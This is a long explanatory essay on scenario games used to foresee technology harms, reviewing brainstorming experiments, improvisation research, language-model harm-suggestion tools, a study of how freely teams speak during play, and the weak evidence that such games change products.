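Gallop's torpedo study offers a good model for a direct test. Researchers would choose a real technology whose harms they know but the teams don't, and give every team 45 minutes. Some teams would list risks, some would hold a premortem, and some would play Fortunately/Unfortunately. A fourth group would list harms, then remedies, then the harms those remedies could cause. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would discard jokes and duplicates before counting the harms. If the fourth group did as well as the Fortunately/Unfortunately teams, the benefit would come from considering remedies rather than from taking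 turns.

A team can run a rough test of this on itself. Before the first round, everyone silently lists risks for ten minutes, and the scribe keeps the lists out of sight. After the discussion, the group checks which harms on its board appear on nobody's list.

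## Does a group find more than people working alone, or than a language model?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared groups that talk with people who think alone, and the people alone have usually produced more ideas. A team that lists risks in silence before playing a scenario game works the way the solitary participants did.

Alex Osborn, who made brainstorming popular, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules asked people to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on earlier suggestions and hold back criticism. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of sets of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. These sets, which psychologists call nominal groups, produced nearly twice as many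 different ideas as the groups that talked.

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of only two people, showed no difference.

### Why talking groups fall behind

Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own to find the cause. In the first, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Each group of four, talking or nominal, used one player-hour. The talking groups averaged 28 different ideas, and the nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 74.5. An assistant rated an average of 2.5 of the talking groups' ideas and 9.5 of the nominal groups' ideas as both original and feasible. The average quality of an idea was about the same in both, so the nominal groups had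 more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas.

One possible cause is free riding, or leaving the work to others when nobody can tell who did what. Diehl and Stroebe told some boys that their individual output would be compared, and others that it would be pooled. Individual comparison raised the number of ideas from about 24 to 32 in talking groups and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, whose members worked alone. Talking groups still produced fewer ideas than nominal ones.

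Another possible cause is fear of being judged. In the second experiment, students brainstormed alone, and some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that a psychology class would watch the recording. Asked how to improve life in the suburbs, unobserved students averaged 63 ideas, those with judges 31, and those expecting a class to watch 37. Fear clearly reduces output, but when the third experiment applied the same threat to groups and individuals, even the most closely judged nominal groups averaged 66 ideas, more than the 52.5 of the best talking groups.

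That left production blocking, the loss that occurs because only one person can speak at a time. Nobody can remove it from a conversation, so Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people in separate rooms. A light came on whenever somebody in another room was speaking, and some participants had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking.

| Situation | Had to wait for others? | Heard others' ideas? | Average ideas from four people |
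|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with headphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, without headphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Ordinary individuals | No | No | 106 |

Only three groups of four took part in each situation, but the pattern is clear. Waiting halved the number of ideas, and hearing other people's suggestions did not make up for the loss.

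It is less clear why waiting does so much damage. The groups were not short of time, since they talked for only 73% of it. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in memory while they wait, which stops them developing new ones. They also suggested that people working alone feel obliged to fill the silence, whereas members of a group can relax while someone else talks. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx explored the first explanation in *Production blocking and idea generation*, using three experiments that simulated the delays for people at computer terminals.

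A 1991 meta-analysis found larger productivity losses in bigger groups, when an experimenter stayed in the room, and when people spoke their ideas onto tape instead of writing them. The researchers thought social causes fitted this pattern better than blocking, which occurs when people must wait their turn to speak. Defenders of the blocking explanation replied that the analysis included too few studies, which varied too few things, to support that conclusion. The lights experiment is better evidence on this point because it switched blocking on and off directly. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of work, also describes blocking as central to the early research.

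### Fifty minutes of speech

Seven people playing Fortunately/Unfortunately for 50 minutes get about seven minutes each to speak, whereas seven people writing alone for the same time get 50 minutes each, or 350 minutes in total.

The sevenfold difference in time would not produce seven times as many harms. Diehl and Stroebe's nominal groups had four times as much time to express ideas as the talking groups, but produced only about two to three times as many ideas. People also run out of ideas. In the first experiment, the talking groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes, and individuals reached that point even sooner. Someone writing about the risks of a car's voice assistant would probably have little left to add after 20 minutes.

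A short period of writing therefore gives most of the benefit. If the seven players each write for ten minutes, they do 70 minutes of thinking between them and still have 40 minutes to play. Diehl and Stroebe recommended a similar order, in which individuals produce the ideas and the group then discusses and evaluates them.

Groups rarely notice that working together makes them less effective. In *Why Groups are less Effective than their Members*, Stroebe and Diehl describe an "illusion of group effectivity" that sustains belief in group brainstorming. They also report that the best remedies for blocking had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. Players may therefore be wrong if they leave a session convinced that they could never have thought of all its ideas by themselves.

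### What pooling leaves out

The experiments counted separate suggestions for problems such as unemployment, whereas in Maria's story the abuse of the urgent mark depended on another player's remedy. A pooled list can contain both "messages distract drivers" and "let schools mark messages as urgent" without anybody noticing that an impatient manager could abuse the mark.

That is a reason to expect groups to gain something from talking, though the evidence is weaker than enthusiasts suppose. Groups following Osborn's rules were already supposed to improve and combine one another's ideas, and they still produced fewer different ideas than people working alone. But counting different ideas may miss the gain, because a harm that everybody knows counts as much as one that appears only after two steps of reasoning.

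Sutton and Hargadon (1996), in *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, objected to the count for another reason. After studying a product design firm, they argued that the experiments judged sessions mainly by how efficiently people produced ideas, without asking how or why organisations use the sessions. A company may want its lawyer and its engineers to hear the same story about Maria, which they would not do if they worked alone and pooled their lists.

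The game could also keep its chain of replies while removing most of the waiting. Seven players would each start with a sheet that has a different "fortunately" opening. Everyone adds an "unfortunately" line, passes the sheet on, and adds a "fortunately" line to the next one. After seven turns the group has seven stories and 49 new lines, 28 of them "unfortunately" lines, compared with at most four in a spoken round of seven lines. Every player also alternates between the two words, so no one writes only good news. None of the experiments above tested this, but it follows from their findings about blocking.

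### Does improvising make people more inventive?

An improvisation game that turns up few harms might still leave people readier to think of others afterwards. Lewis and Lovatt (2013), in *Breaking away from set patterns of thinking*, measured divergent thinking, the ability to find many answers to an open question, before and after people improvised. Scores rose after verbal and musical improvisation but not after control tasks. Changes in mood did not explain the result for verbal improvisation.

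Lewis's doctoral thesis, *The Relationship Between Improvisation and Cognition*, describes an experiment on verbal improvisation with 41 psychology students. For 20 minutes, about half of them did exercises such as making up a story from three random words, while the rest talked about things like their last weekend. Before and after, each student had three minutes to list unusual uses for a paperclip or a remote control.

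| Average score per student | Improvisers before | Improvisers after | Talkers before | Talkers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid uses | 5.3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Different categories of use | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Uses that hardly anyone else gave | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

After Lewis corrected for running several tests at once, only the gain in rare uses remained statistically significant. On a second task, which asked students to turn printed circles or triangles into drawings, the improvisers gained more than the talkers in valid drawings and in originality, but neither difference was quite significant in the main analysis. Across the thesis, improvisation did not improve convergent thinking, the search for a single right answer. A team might therefore hope for more unusual suggestions after a game, but has no reason to expect better judgement about them.

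*No kidding* (Wadley, 2020), written for the University of Michigan, summarises similar experiments by Peter Felsman, Sanuri Gunawardena and Colleen Seifert. Twenty minutes of improvisation raised divergent thinking more than a session of ordinary social tasks, such as choosing a friend to talk about. Both groups felt happier and more comfortable with uncertainty. When the comparison group had to follow a script, only the improvisers felt happier and more comfortable with uncertainty.

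Thinking of two more uses for a paperclip is very different from foreseeing that a manager will abuse a safety feature. Still, the result suggests that players could write a second silent list straight after the game, when any loosening of their thinking should be strongest. The scribe would compare it with the list they wrote beforehand, bearing in mind that people who only chatted also improved slightly the second time.

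### Choosing the players and the turns

The brainstorming studies support keeping groups small. In one that Diehl and Stroebe review, groups of five, seven and nine talked together, and the larger the group, the further it fell behind the same number of people working alone. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, recruited four to seven people for each workshop because, they say, fewer than four limits the range of ideas and more than seven leads to blocking. The 2021 workshop on talking to cars also planned for four to seven. Four is probably better than seven for finding harms, since each player gets over 12 minutes of a 50-minute session instead of about seven minutes. Eight colleagues would do better to split into two groups and compare notes.

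A fixed order of speaking helps a little. Thomas Bouchard found in 1972 that groups produced more when members contributed in sequence and had to say "pass" if they had nothing to add. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that this reduces free riding, because everybody notices who passes. Players of Fortunately/Unfortunately already take turns in order. If they could also pass, someone who is stuck would not have to fill the turn with a weak joke, and the scribe could return to that player in the discussion.

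Equal participation seems to help groups in general. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) summarises research on small groups doing many kinds of task, including brainstorming and negotiation. Groups whose members spoke in roughly equal amounts did better, and the members' individual intelligence mattered much less than how they interacted.

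Yang and Sandberg also report a "diversity bonus" for groups whose members know different things and reason in different ways, if they share a goal. Some studies found that varied groups of non-experts could outperform groups of similar experts. Barnett and colleagues add that the usual reliance on experts to foresee a technology's risks is prone to bias, and that laypeople or experts from neighbouring fields can make scenarios more realistic. For Maria's car, adding a school secretary to the group may help more than adding a sixth engineer.

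Experts can also inhibit other participants. In a 1969 experiment, people produced the fewest ideas when the organisers told them that every other member had experience of such groups, and the most when nobody claimed any experience. A facilitator can delay introductions until everyone has written a first list. Differences in rank within a company can also make people less candid.

For the same reasons, players should write down their own ideas and hand them to the scribe, who records the discussion. Street found in 1974 that groups of three were more productive when members wrote down their own ideas than when they dictated to a recorder. Ten minutes is a sensible limit for coming up with ideas on one opening, since Diehl and Stroebe's groups had few ideas left after that.

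Scoring should wait until people have finished contributing, because they produced more when they knew someone would count their contributions but less when they knew someone would rate the quality. A facilitator can ask everyone for six lines without harm, but the Card Czar in What Could Go Wrong?, who picks a winner every round, may discourage players who fear their card is dull.

Outside judges score independently but may not understand an idea from one written line. *Farsight* (2024), which presents a tool for people building AI applications, had three raters score each harm that its participants collected. On a four-point scale, they rated the likelihood that an email summariser would leak other users' messages as 3, 1 and 2. A group that discusses the leak can ask how the software stores messages, but its members will also influence one another. Yang and Sandberg report that such influence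 sometimes improves a group's answers and sometimes destroys the independent information in the group. A good compromise is for members to score in silence first, then discuss the harms whose scores differed most.

### Software that suggests harms

Language models can also supply ideas, and they aren't limited by fatigue or turn-taking. Some tools use a model to suggest possible harms, and others use it to find harms that have already happened.

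Of the tools introduced earlier, AHA! generates possible harms and BLIP finds harms in online articles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which concerns practitioners who see no need for responsible-AI work, describes AHA! as following a fixed line of reasoning to keep its examples varied. *RiskLens* describes two more tools, ExploreGen and Farsight. ExploreGen starts a step earlier, by suggesting uses for a technology and sorting them by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. Farsight compares the prompt that a developer is writing with reports of past incidents and shows the closest ones. It also generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms that the developer can edit.

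The 42 participants in Farsight's user study collected 895 different harms, or about 21 each. That total includes both harms that participants thought of and harms that the software generated and participants kept, so it does not show which source was better. The examples for the email summariser include obvious harms, such as a summary that omits something crucial, and less obvious ones, such as the feature putting words in other people's mouths.

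RiskLens, developed at the University of Illinois, looks for precedents more systematically, using a collection of 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products. When a user describes a new product, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns it one value in each of eight categories, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A formula then scores every incident by how many of these values it shares with the product and how similar their descriptions are. The user sees the top five incidents, with a scenario written by a language model to show how a similar failure could occur in the new product.

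In a study with 21 people familiar with AI, users considered a broader range of risks with RiskLens and used incidents to justify their judgements. They also noticed that the eight categories left out some things, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, so the researchers added 13 more categories. The researchers' headline figure is that the original system beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, as judged by a language model, with a sample checked against human judgements. This figure measures how relevant the incidents seemed, and is weak evidence of how many harms a team would otherwise have missed.

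Precedents have the advantage over scenario games that the harm really occurred. They are less help with new kinds of harm. No database would contain the abuse of Maria's urgent mark, because nobody has built the mark, though a good search might find people abusing some other emergency channel.

### A model in the room

In June and July 2025, Govers and colleagues ran ten 105-minute workshops with 54 people in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Six groups discussed a chatbot companion and four discussed software for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. Every group listed benefits and risks and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Half the groups could use GPT-4.1, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models but is now old.

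| What the groups listed | Chatbot, with model | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with model | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The groups with the model listed 48% more items about the chatbot. For the kidney software, the counts show a 41% increase, although Govers and colleagues report 22% in their text. Either way, the number of risks grew least. Groups with the model found more than twice as many benefits of the chatbot but only a fifth more risks, or about five extra per group. With three groups on each side, one unusually talkative group could account for those extra risks.

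Five raters scored each item. For the chatbot, they rated the risks from groups with the model as more plausible, probable and severe, but no more novel. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves tended to be about whole systems and long periods, while the model's were mostly about what the model itself might get wrong. A team relying on GPT-4.1 would have been better placed to find bad advice from a chatbot than the effects on a town where half the teenagers confide in one.

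Less than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the model. If that share held for the chatbot groups, the people in them wrote at least 182 items themselves, compared with 163 in the groups without the model. The model may have saved them time or started them on new subjects, or the chatbot groups may have been better to begin with.

In preliminary workshops, Govers and colleagues tried a version of their language-model tool that offered ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes. One participant called it "patronising", and the others in that trial disliked having to stop and read. The final version gave hints only when asked. Groups mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and one person admitted that the group then became "less critical of what the tool said". Participants liked it best as an assistant that sorted their notes into clusters or found real incidents,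 such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots.

These complaints concern how people think together, and a more capable model will not necessarily remove them. The results on quality are more likely to become outdated. Govers and colleagues saw little improvement on kidney allocation, which they attributed to both the model's and the team's limits on a specialised subject. Much stronger models have appeared since the summer of 2025, so a repeat could easily give a different result. Neither the original experiment nor a repeat would show whether the model could do as well without the group, because no condition had the model work alone.

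The number of harms found is a poor basis for that comparison. A model can list 200 in about a minute, but if a team needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one, the list will take 100 minutes to review, twice as long as the game. People still have to decide which harms deserve attention, and players who have just argued about a scenario may be better prepared to do that than people reading through a long list.

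### How much the lists overlap

Using a language model may also reduce variety across teams. Govers and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser which, according to its title, found that generative AI improves individual creativity but "reduces the collective diversity of novel content". If ten carmakers ask the same model about voice assistants, they may all prepare for the same harms and miss the same others. The ratings in the 2025 workshops don't show whether this happens, because they measured whether a risk was specific to the product, and a specific risk can still appear on every team's list.

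A team can measure how much its players' lists of harms overlap with a language model's, as long as the players finish their lists before they see the model's. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many harms both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose the players list 30 different harms and the model lists 40, with 20 on both lists. The model has found two-thirds of the players' harms. If it has also found two-thirds of all the harms, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both have missed about ten.

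The true number is probably higher, because some harms are much easier to think of than others, whereas fish in a lake are about equally easy to catch. Distraction, for example, comes to mind much more easily than a manager's misuse of an urgent mark. People and models will both name the easy harms, which inflates the overlap between their lists and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

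## Do players speak more freely, and does anything change afterwards?

A list of harms can also be incomplete because someone knows of a harm and doesn't mention it. Designers of scenario games hope that play will make colleagues speak more frankly, and that this will lead to better products. Widder and colleagues examined both hopes in *Power and Play*, the study in which working teams drew cards such as "autonomous food delivery" and "locusts".

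### Four teams and their interviews

Widder and colleagues wanted to know what gives people a "license to critique", meaning room to raise concerns that the official standards don't list. The phrase comes from research on corporate sustainability standards. Many teams were reluctant to let researchers sit in on their companies' ethics meetings, which involve trade secrets and legal risk. So the researchers had existing teams play What Could Go Wrong?, which uses imaginary products, and asked them to compare the conversation with the ones they have at work.

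They recruited 16 people in four teams, all of which had discussed the ethics of AI before.

| Team | Players | What the team does | Manager present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company, first team | 5 | Develops AI hardware that observes and helps factory workers | No |
| Same company, second team | 3 | Advises on the ethics of the company's products | Yes |
| Media streaming company | 4 | Builds algorithmic features and checks them for ethical problems | No |
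| Activist collective | 4 | Campaigns about policing and prison technology in its city | Has no such hierarchy |

The sessions lasted 90 minutes. The company teams met online, as they usually did, and the activists met in person with a printed deck. During the online sessions, the researchers kept their cameras off unless they were answering a question. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 players gave individual interviews averaging 34 minutes. The interviewers asked how the game differed from earlier discussions and whether players had felt able to raise concerns or disagree.

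To analyse the recordings, David Widder first labelled the relevant passages in six transcripts and grouped the labels into five themes. The researchers then applied the themes to all the transcripts, met about once a week, and relabelled the material whenever a new theme appeared.

A study like this can show in detail why people think they speak up or stay silent, but not how common those reasons are. Widder and colleagues warn against applying the results elsewhere without further research. The study also can't prove that the players were franker than usual, because nobody recorded their ordinary meetings. It describes colleagues who consider ethics a waste of time only through other people's accounts. Martelaro, one of the four researchers, had designed the game with Ju. This is a reason for some caution about the praise, but it makes the study's doubts about the game more convincing.

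### Out of scope

Widder and colleagues use "scope" for what a team believes it can or will act on. Calling a concern out of scope lets a team drop it without anyone having to say that it is wrong. One player recalled that when somebody told a large meeting at the streaming company about the climate impact of large language models, people ignored the point because they had been told to use the models. The same player's colleagues described engineers who answered a concern with "that's an edge case, that's never going to happen".

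Lack of time and the habit of looking for a technical fix narrow the scope further. A streaming employee said the company's ethics tools focused more on fairly specific questions, such as the use of protected demographic information, than on effects on society. Some people also leave the subject to specialists. One man on the factory team said a committee and a designated colleague handled such questions, while others thought this division of labour was a serious problem.

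These limits may also not apply once people stop seeing a concern as ethical. One player said that a problem big enough to threaten a product's success becomes a "product question" instead. That suggests people treat the ethical label itself as a sign that a matter can wait.

Competent, well-meaning teams can leave some harms off their lists because those harms are outside their scope. If a manager marks every message to Maria as urgent, that is bad behavior by an employer, and a team responsible for the car's software could reasonably say that employers are not its business. Similarly, the Post Office prosecutions would have been out of scope for anyone whose job was to fix Horizon's accounting errors.

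### Bosses, engineers and friends

Players on the factory team noticed that their boss was absent and that their employer wasn't recording them. One said of the discussion that "it's not going to impact my paycheck next month". A streaming employee had talked during the game about worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops. She said she wouldn't raise those subjects with managers in the room.

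The team that played with its manager disagreed. Its members said that nobody censored themselves and that they were all peers. They evaluate and criticize products for a living, so their manager's presence may matter less to them than it would to a product team. They may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that their manager silences them. The team had only three people, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

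Colleagues who aren't managers can inhibit people too. A woman on the factory team talked about privacy and fairness with everyone, but about AI replacing workers only with colleagues she thought were interested. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted her own objections: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". A senior man noticed that a young new colleague wasn't speaking up. A facilitator who put the young man's silence down to production blocking (having to wait for a turn to speak) might give him more time without making it easier for him to disagree.

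The activists had no boss to fear, but one of them still felt watched. She said she might have been "goofier" with other people, but stayed on topic because her fellow players were so critical. A group that expects its members to be critical may discourage jokes or praise.

Facilitators can reduce some of this pressure by leaving managers out of the first session and having players write before they talk. Judgment Call's shuffled reviews would also help the junior colleague object.

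### The card that said "random crashes"

Players said the random cards took them away from familiar subjects. An employee who works on content recommendation said it was easy to get into a rut, and that an example from another field exposed gaps in her thinking. People also read the same card differently and drew on their own lives. One said delivery apps had put the juice seller on her street corner in India out of business, and another recalled protests against advertising on the metro in Saint Petersburg. The company players said they usually discussed measurable harm to users, while the game led them to discuss effects on society.

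On the factory team, the card "random crashes" prompted a man to say that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told these colleagues, although they build physical systems and often discuss safety. In their interviews, the colleagues said they had been shocked.

This disclosure is better evidence than the players' general impressions because it happened during the game. One team member had first-hand knowledge of a fatal accident, which the team's ordinary safety discussions had never brought out. But the story came from memory and didn't require players to imagine a future. A team could take five minutes, without any cards, to ask directly whether anyone has seen a machine hurt somebody, though a person who has kept such a story private may find it easier to tell when a card happens to raise the subject.

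### Safe because nothing depends on it

Imaginary products also made players less defensive. A member of the ethics team had seen this in earlier training sessions. When people discussed a hypothetical case, they could accept that things go wrong without anyone intending it, and they didn't feel accused. When the same people turned to their own projects, they worried about how the projects would look and stopped expanding on what could go wrong.

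Widder and colleagues conclude that people speak openly because no one will have to delay a launch or ask a superior for permission, and that this also keeps the discussion from having consequences. One player described the session as "almost like a team building exercise". Another complained that teams regularly have good conversations and then fail to turn them into something they can use.

One remedy would be to make the game compulsory before release, but a member of the ethics team expected people to resist anything that felt like a checklist. She also said she enjoys dystopian fiction but wouldn't bring its themes to an ethical impact assessment, the formal review of a product's possible harms. If the company made the game part of that review, players might censor themselves there too.

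The researchers present this as likely. They didn't check months later whether any of the companies had changed a product, and the players worked with imaginary products, not ones their companies were about to release. A team that played with cards about its own product might have found the game more useful, or might have become as defensive as the trainees.

### Jokes or allies?

The designers of these games expected a light mood to help people talk. Martelaro and Ju argued that a "little lightheartedness can promote more productive conversation about otherwise negative topics". Microsoft says games can help create safe spaces. Edwards and colleagues wanted a creative, lighthearted mood.

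The interviews partly support this. People found it easier to talk, but they mostly attributed that to the imaginary products, the absence of managers and the structure of the cards. A serious discussion of an invented product, with no managers present, might work as well as a funny one. Easier conversation also doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act on what was said, and Widder and colleagues say it is still unknown how such talk could prevent harm from real work.

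Humor also isn't enough to make people want to play. *Dilemmas @ Work*, a prototype in *Beyond Riding* (2025), adapted Cards Against Humanity to teach passengers about the problems ride-hail drivers face. Participants in the first workshop with drivers ranked it lowest of the prototypes. They thought a game about driving should be played during a ride, and one doubted many people would play it at all.

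Widder and colleagues suggest that the games have a more modest benefit in helping players find allies. A streaming employee said the session showed her "who my allies are in this fight". The woman who had avoided talking with certain colleagues about lost jobs had assumed they weren't interested, and she was glad to hear them think aloud. People who know that others share their concern can raise it together, which makes it harder for a manager to dismiss.

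This too is a prediction, since the researchers interviewed players soon after the game and didn't follow the alliances. Players also take a risk by revealing their views, because colleagues can remember them after the game. Alliances don't always succeed either. In 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which had made Judgment Call, and members of the team asked an executive to reconsider. According to Platformer, which obtained a recording, he declined and cited pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

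### The missing evidence of change

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a harm identified in a scenario game led to a change in a product or policy, and researchers have rarely looked for one. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications that evaluate 27 tools for making AI more responsible, including checklists, software and workshop guides. Most of the evaluations were small, took place in laboratories and focused on whether the tool was easy to use. Few examined whether it changed how people develop AI.

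Research on speculative design has the same gap. Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, reviewed 32 case studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted their results into ethical risks, wider implications and values. All three are kinds of reflection, and the classification has no category for changes to a product. Most of the papers also gave little detail about how the activity worked and what came of it. *What If We Work Together?* (2026), which used stories and storyboards to consider the place of designers in open-source software, also gives "fostering reflections" as its aim in its subtitle.

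Part of the gap comes from how reviewers define the subject. Barnett and colleagues wanted studies of effects on society, so at the last stage of selecting their 59 papers they rejected seven that used similar techniques to improve particular features of existing technology. That was a sensible boundary, but it removed papers in which a design change was most likely. They also quote a consultant who was delighted with one scenario tool and predicted that "customers would love it", but this doesn't show that any customer changed anything.

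The few reports of what happened next are discouraging. *Patterns of Patterns II* (2023) describes a 2022 conference workshop on methods for thinking about the future. The attendees gave plenty of advice on improving the methods but took on no actions themselves, and the organisers decided to make it clearer next time that they wanted attendees to do so. The 2021 workshop on talking to cars has left no public research agenda.

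Other exercises have led to changes when teams worked on their own products. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) reports that three AI product teams found and fixed features that could exclude some users. They used GenderMag, a walkthrough in which a team goes through its product step by step as an invented user, or persona. The teams also improved the method. One pointed out that when ordinary software goes wrong, either the user or the interface is at fault, but with AI products, the AI can also be wrong. The team suggested splitting the walkthrough into two branches, one where the persona believes the AI and one where the persona doubts it.

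This exercise resembles a scenario game because people imagine a user and follow the consequences. But each problem belongs to a particular step of a product that the team controls, so somebody knows what to fix. The exercise is narrow, though. A walkthrough of Maria's car might show that the urgent mark confuses her, but it would probably miss the manager who abuses the mark, because he never touches her screen.

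### Getting a harm from the table to a decision

A team could hold two meetings to get both frank talk and changes to the real product. In the first, players discuss an invented product without managers present. In the second, people who can change the real product review the harms the players identified, and nobody has to say who raised them. No one has tested this arrangement, but several findings suggest how to run it.

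The players shouldn't decide alone what goes on the record. Barnett and colleagues describe a study of model cards, documents that report how developers evaluated a machine-learning model. Because of the cards, people thought about the ethics of their decisions but wrote down only the ones they considered ethical. A separate scribe would record the embarrassing items too.

Companies have a reason to dislike such a record. Platformer points out that ethics teams may spell out risks that could cause legal trouble if they came out in a lawsuit. Leaving out names protects the players but not the company, so a legal department may prefer no notes. Before the session, the scribe should settle who will see the notes and tell the players, because a promise made afterwards can't affect what they say.

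Someone also has to be responsible for each harm. Martelaro and Ju's 2020 workshop spent ten of its 120 minutes on closing remarks and next steps, which is too little time to assign work. In the second meeting, every harm on the list could get a named person with authority over that part of the product, a date, and one of three written answers: change the product, investigate, or accept the harm and say why. The last answer matters most for harms like the AirTag's, which the company may have known about.

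These answers fit naturally in a formal impact assessment. The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed considered consequences mainly when a form required it, so an official question gets people's attention. The assessment should include the game's results but not the game itself, for the reason the ethics team gave. Microsoft's toolkit has similar steps, called Harms Modeling and Community Jury.

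The form of the output may also matter. Mauri and colleagues found that projects that made an object from the future, such as a mock app or a consent form, mostly identified specific risks, while written scenarios more often identified broad implications and values. This pattern comes from 32 varied projects, and the designers' aims may have determined both the form and the result. Still, an engineer will probably find it easier to act on a mock screen showing 14 urgent messages than on a sentence about overbearing managers.

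Some researchers have recently tried to connect speculation to practice from the start. Emily Wong, Fraser Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Futures*, worked for 18 months with people from architecture, engineering and construction. They alternated between mapping how the industry works, including the feedback loops that keep skilled workers scarce, and imagining futures. They used the map to find where a small intervention could have a large effect, and the scenarios to ask whether people would like the result. They warn that speculative design can conflict with corporate objectives. Their main results are a procedure and a set of tensions between planned solutions and desired futures, so even this long collaboration is weak evidence that speculation changes what companies do. *Designing Desirable Futures Through Speculative Artifacts*, a study of two design studios, also proposes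 a process that ends with "redirecting", but two studios can't show how often that step succeeds.

### Ethics for show

Critics of responsible-AI programmes suspect that a company can use them to look careful while changing nothing. A game takes especially little staff time, seven and a half hours in total if five employees play for 90 minutes, and the company can then say that its teams discuss the ethics of their products.

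The evidence for this charge comes from related practices. Berman and colleagues cite research showing that companies can co-opt algorithmic impact assessments, which are supposed to expose the risks of their systems, for their own ends. Widder and colleagues cite a satirical paper by Os Keyes and others about a system that turns elderly people into nutritious slurry and still satisfies the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. The joke is that standards for building a system well don't cover whether it should be built at all. Meeting a standard can also be taken as approval, which ends the discussion.

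Games are harder than checklists to misuse as certification, because a team can't complete a random deck the way it can complete a checklist. Drawing a card such as "locusts" is no reason to certify a car. But companies can use games for publicity just as easily as checklists, since a photograph of smiling employees holding cards looks good whatever they said during the game.

In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. The team warned that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.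 The memo didn't come from a game, but it included a specific harm, tests and proposed remedies, which game notes usually lack. It also described the harm to artists as a risk to Microsoft's brand, which made the concern a "product question".

Microsoft later closed the team. Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) reports the company's defence that people within the product teams are now accountable for applying its principles. That could be an improvement, since engineers can change the product themselves, while a central adviser can only ask them to. But it could also leave the work to people whose managers want a quick launch, and Widder's players said they kept quiet in that situation.

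Nobody has measured whether companies that play these games do less of the harder work, so the charge that the games are ethics for show is unproven. Outsiders could judge a particular company better if it published what it changed, delayed or abandoned after a session. They should also ask whether the players were allowed to conclude that the company shouldn't build the product.

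## Can a game show how likely a harm is?

When a team shows its list of harms to the people who control the product, somebody will ask how likely each one is. Experiments on judgement give the players several reasons to distrust any feeling that they know the answer, since that feeling may come from having just heard a story that made sense at every step.

### Seven lines at 70%

Suppose a round has seven lines, and each line has a 70% chance of coming true if all the lines before it have, which is generous for an improvised story. The chance that the first two lines both come true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For the first four lines it is 24%, and for all seven it is 8%. Each line would need to be about 91% likely, given the lines before it, for the whole story to have an even chance.

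Listeners usually feel the opposite. Each line of Maria's story gives somebody a reason to act or explains what went wrong, so the story seems more believable as it gets longer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of mistake, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, the conjunction fallacy. The judgment can't be right, because whenever both things happen, each one happens. In their best-known example, most people who read about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

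Tversky and Kahneman (1983) also tested stories about the future in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In 1982 they asked 245 students about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and averaged 3.1%. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, made the same error when they estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Those who read only about the break averaged 0.14%, while those whose version also had the Soviet Union invading Poland averaged 0.47%.

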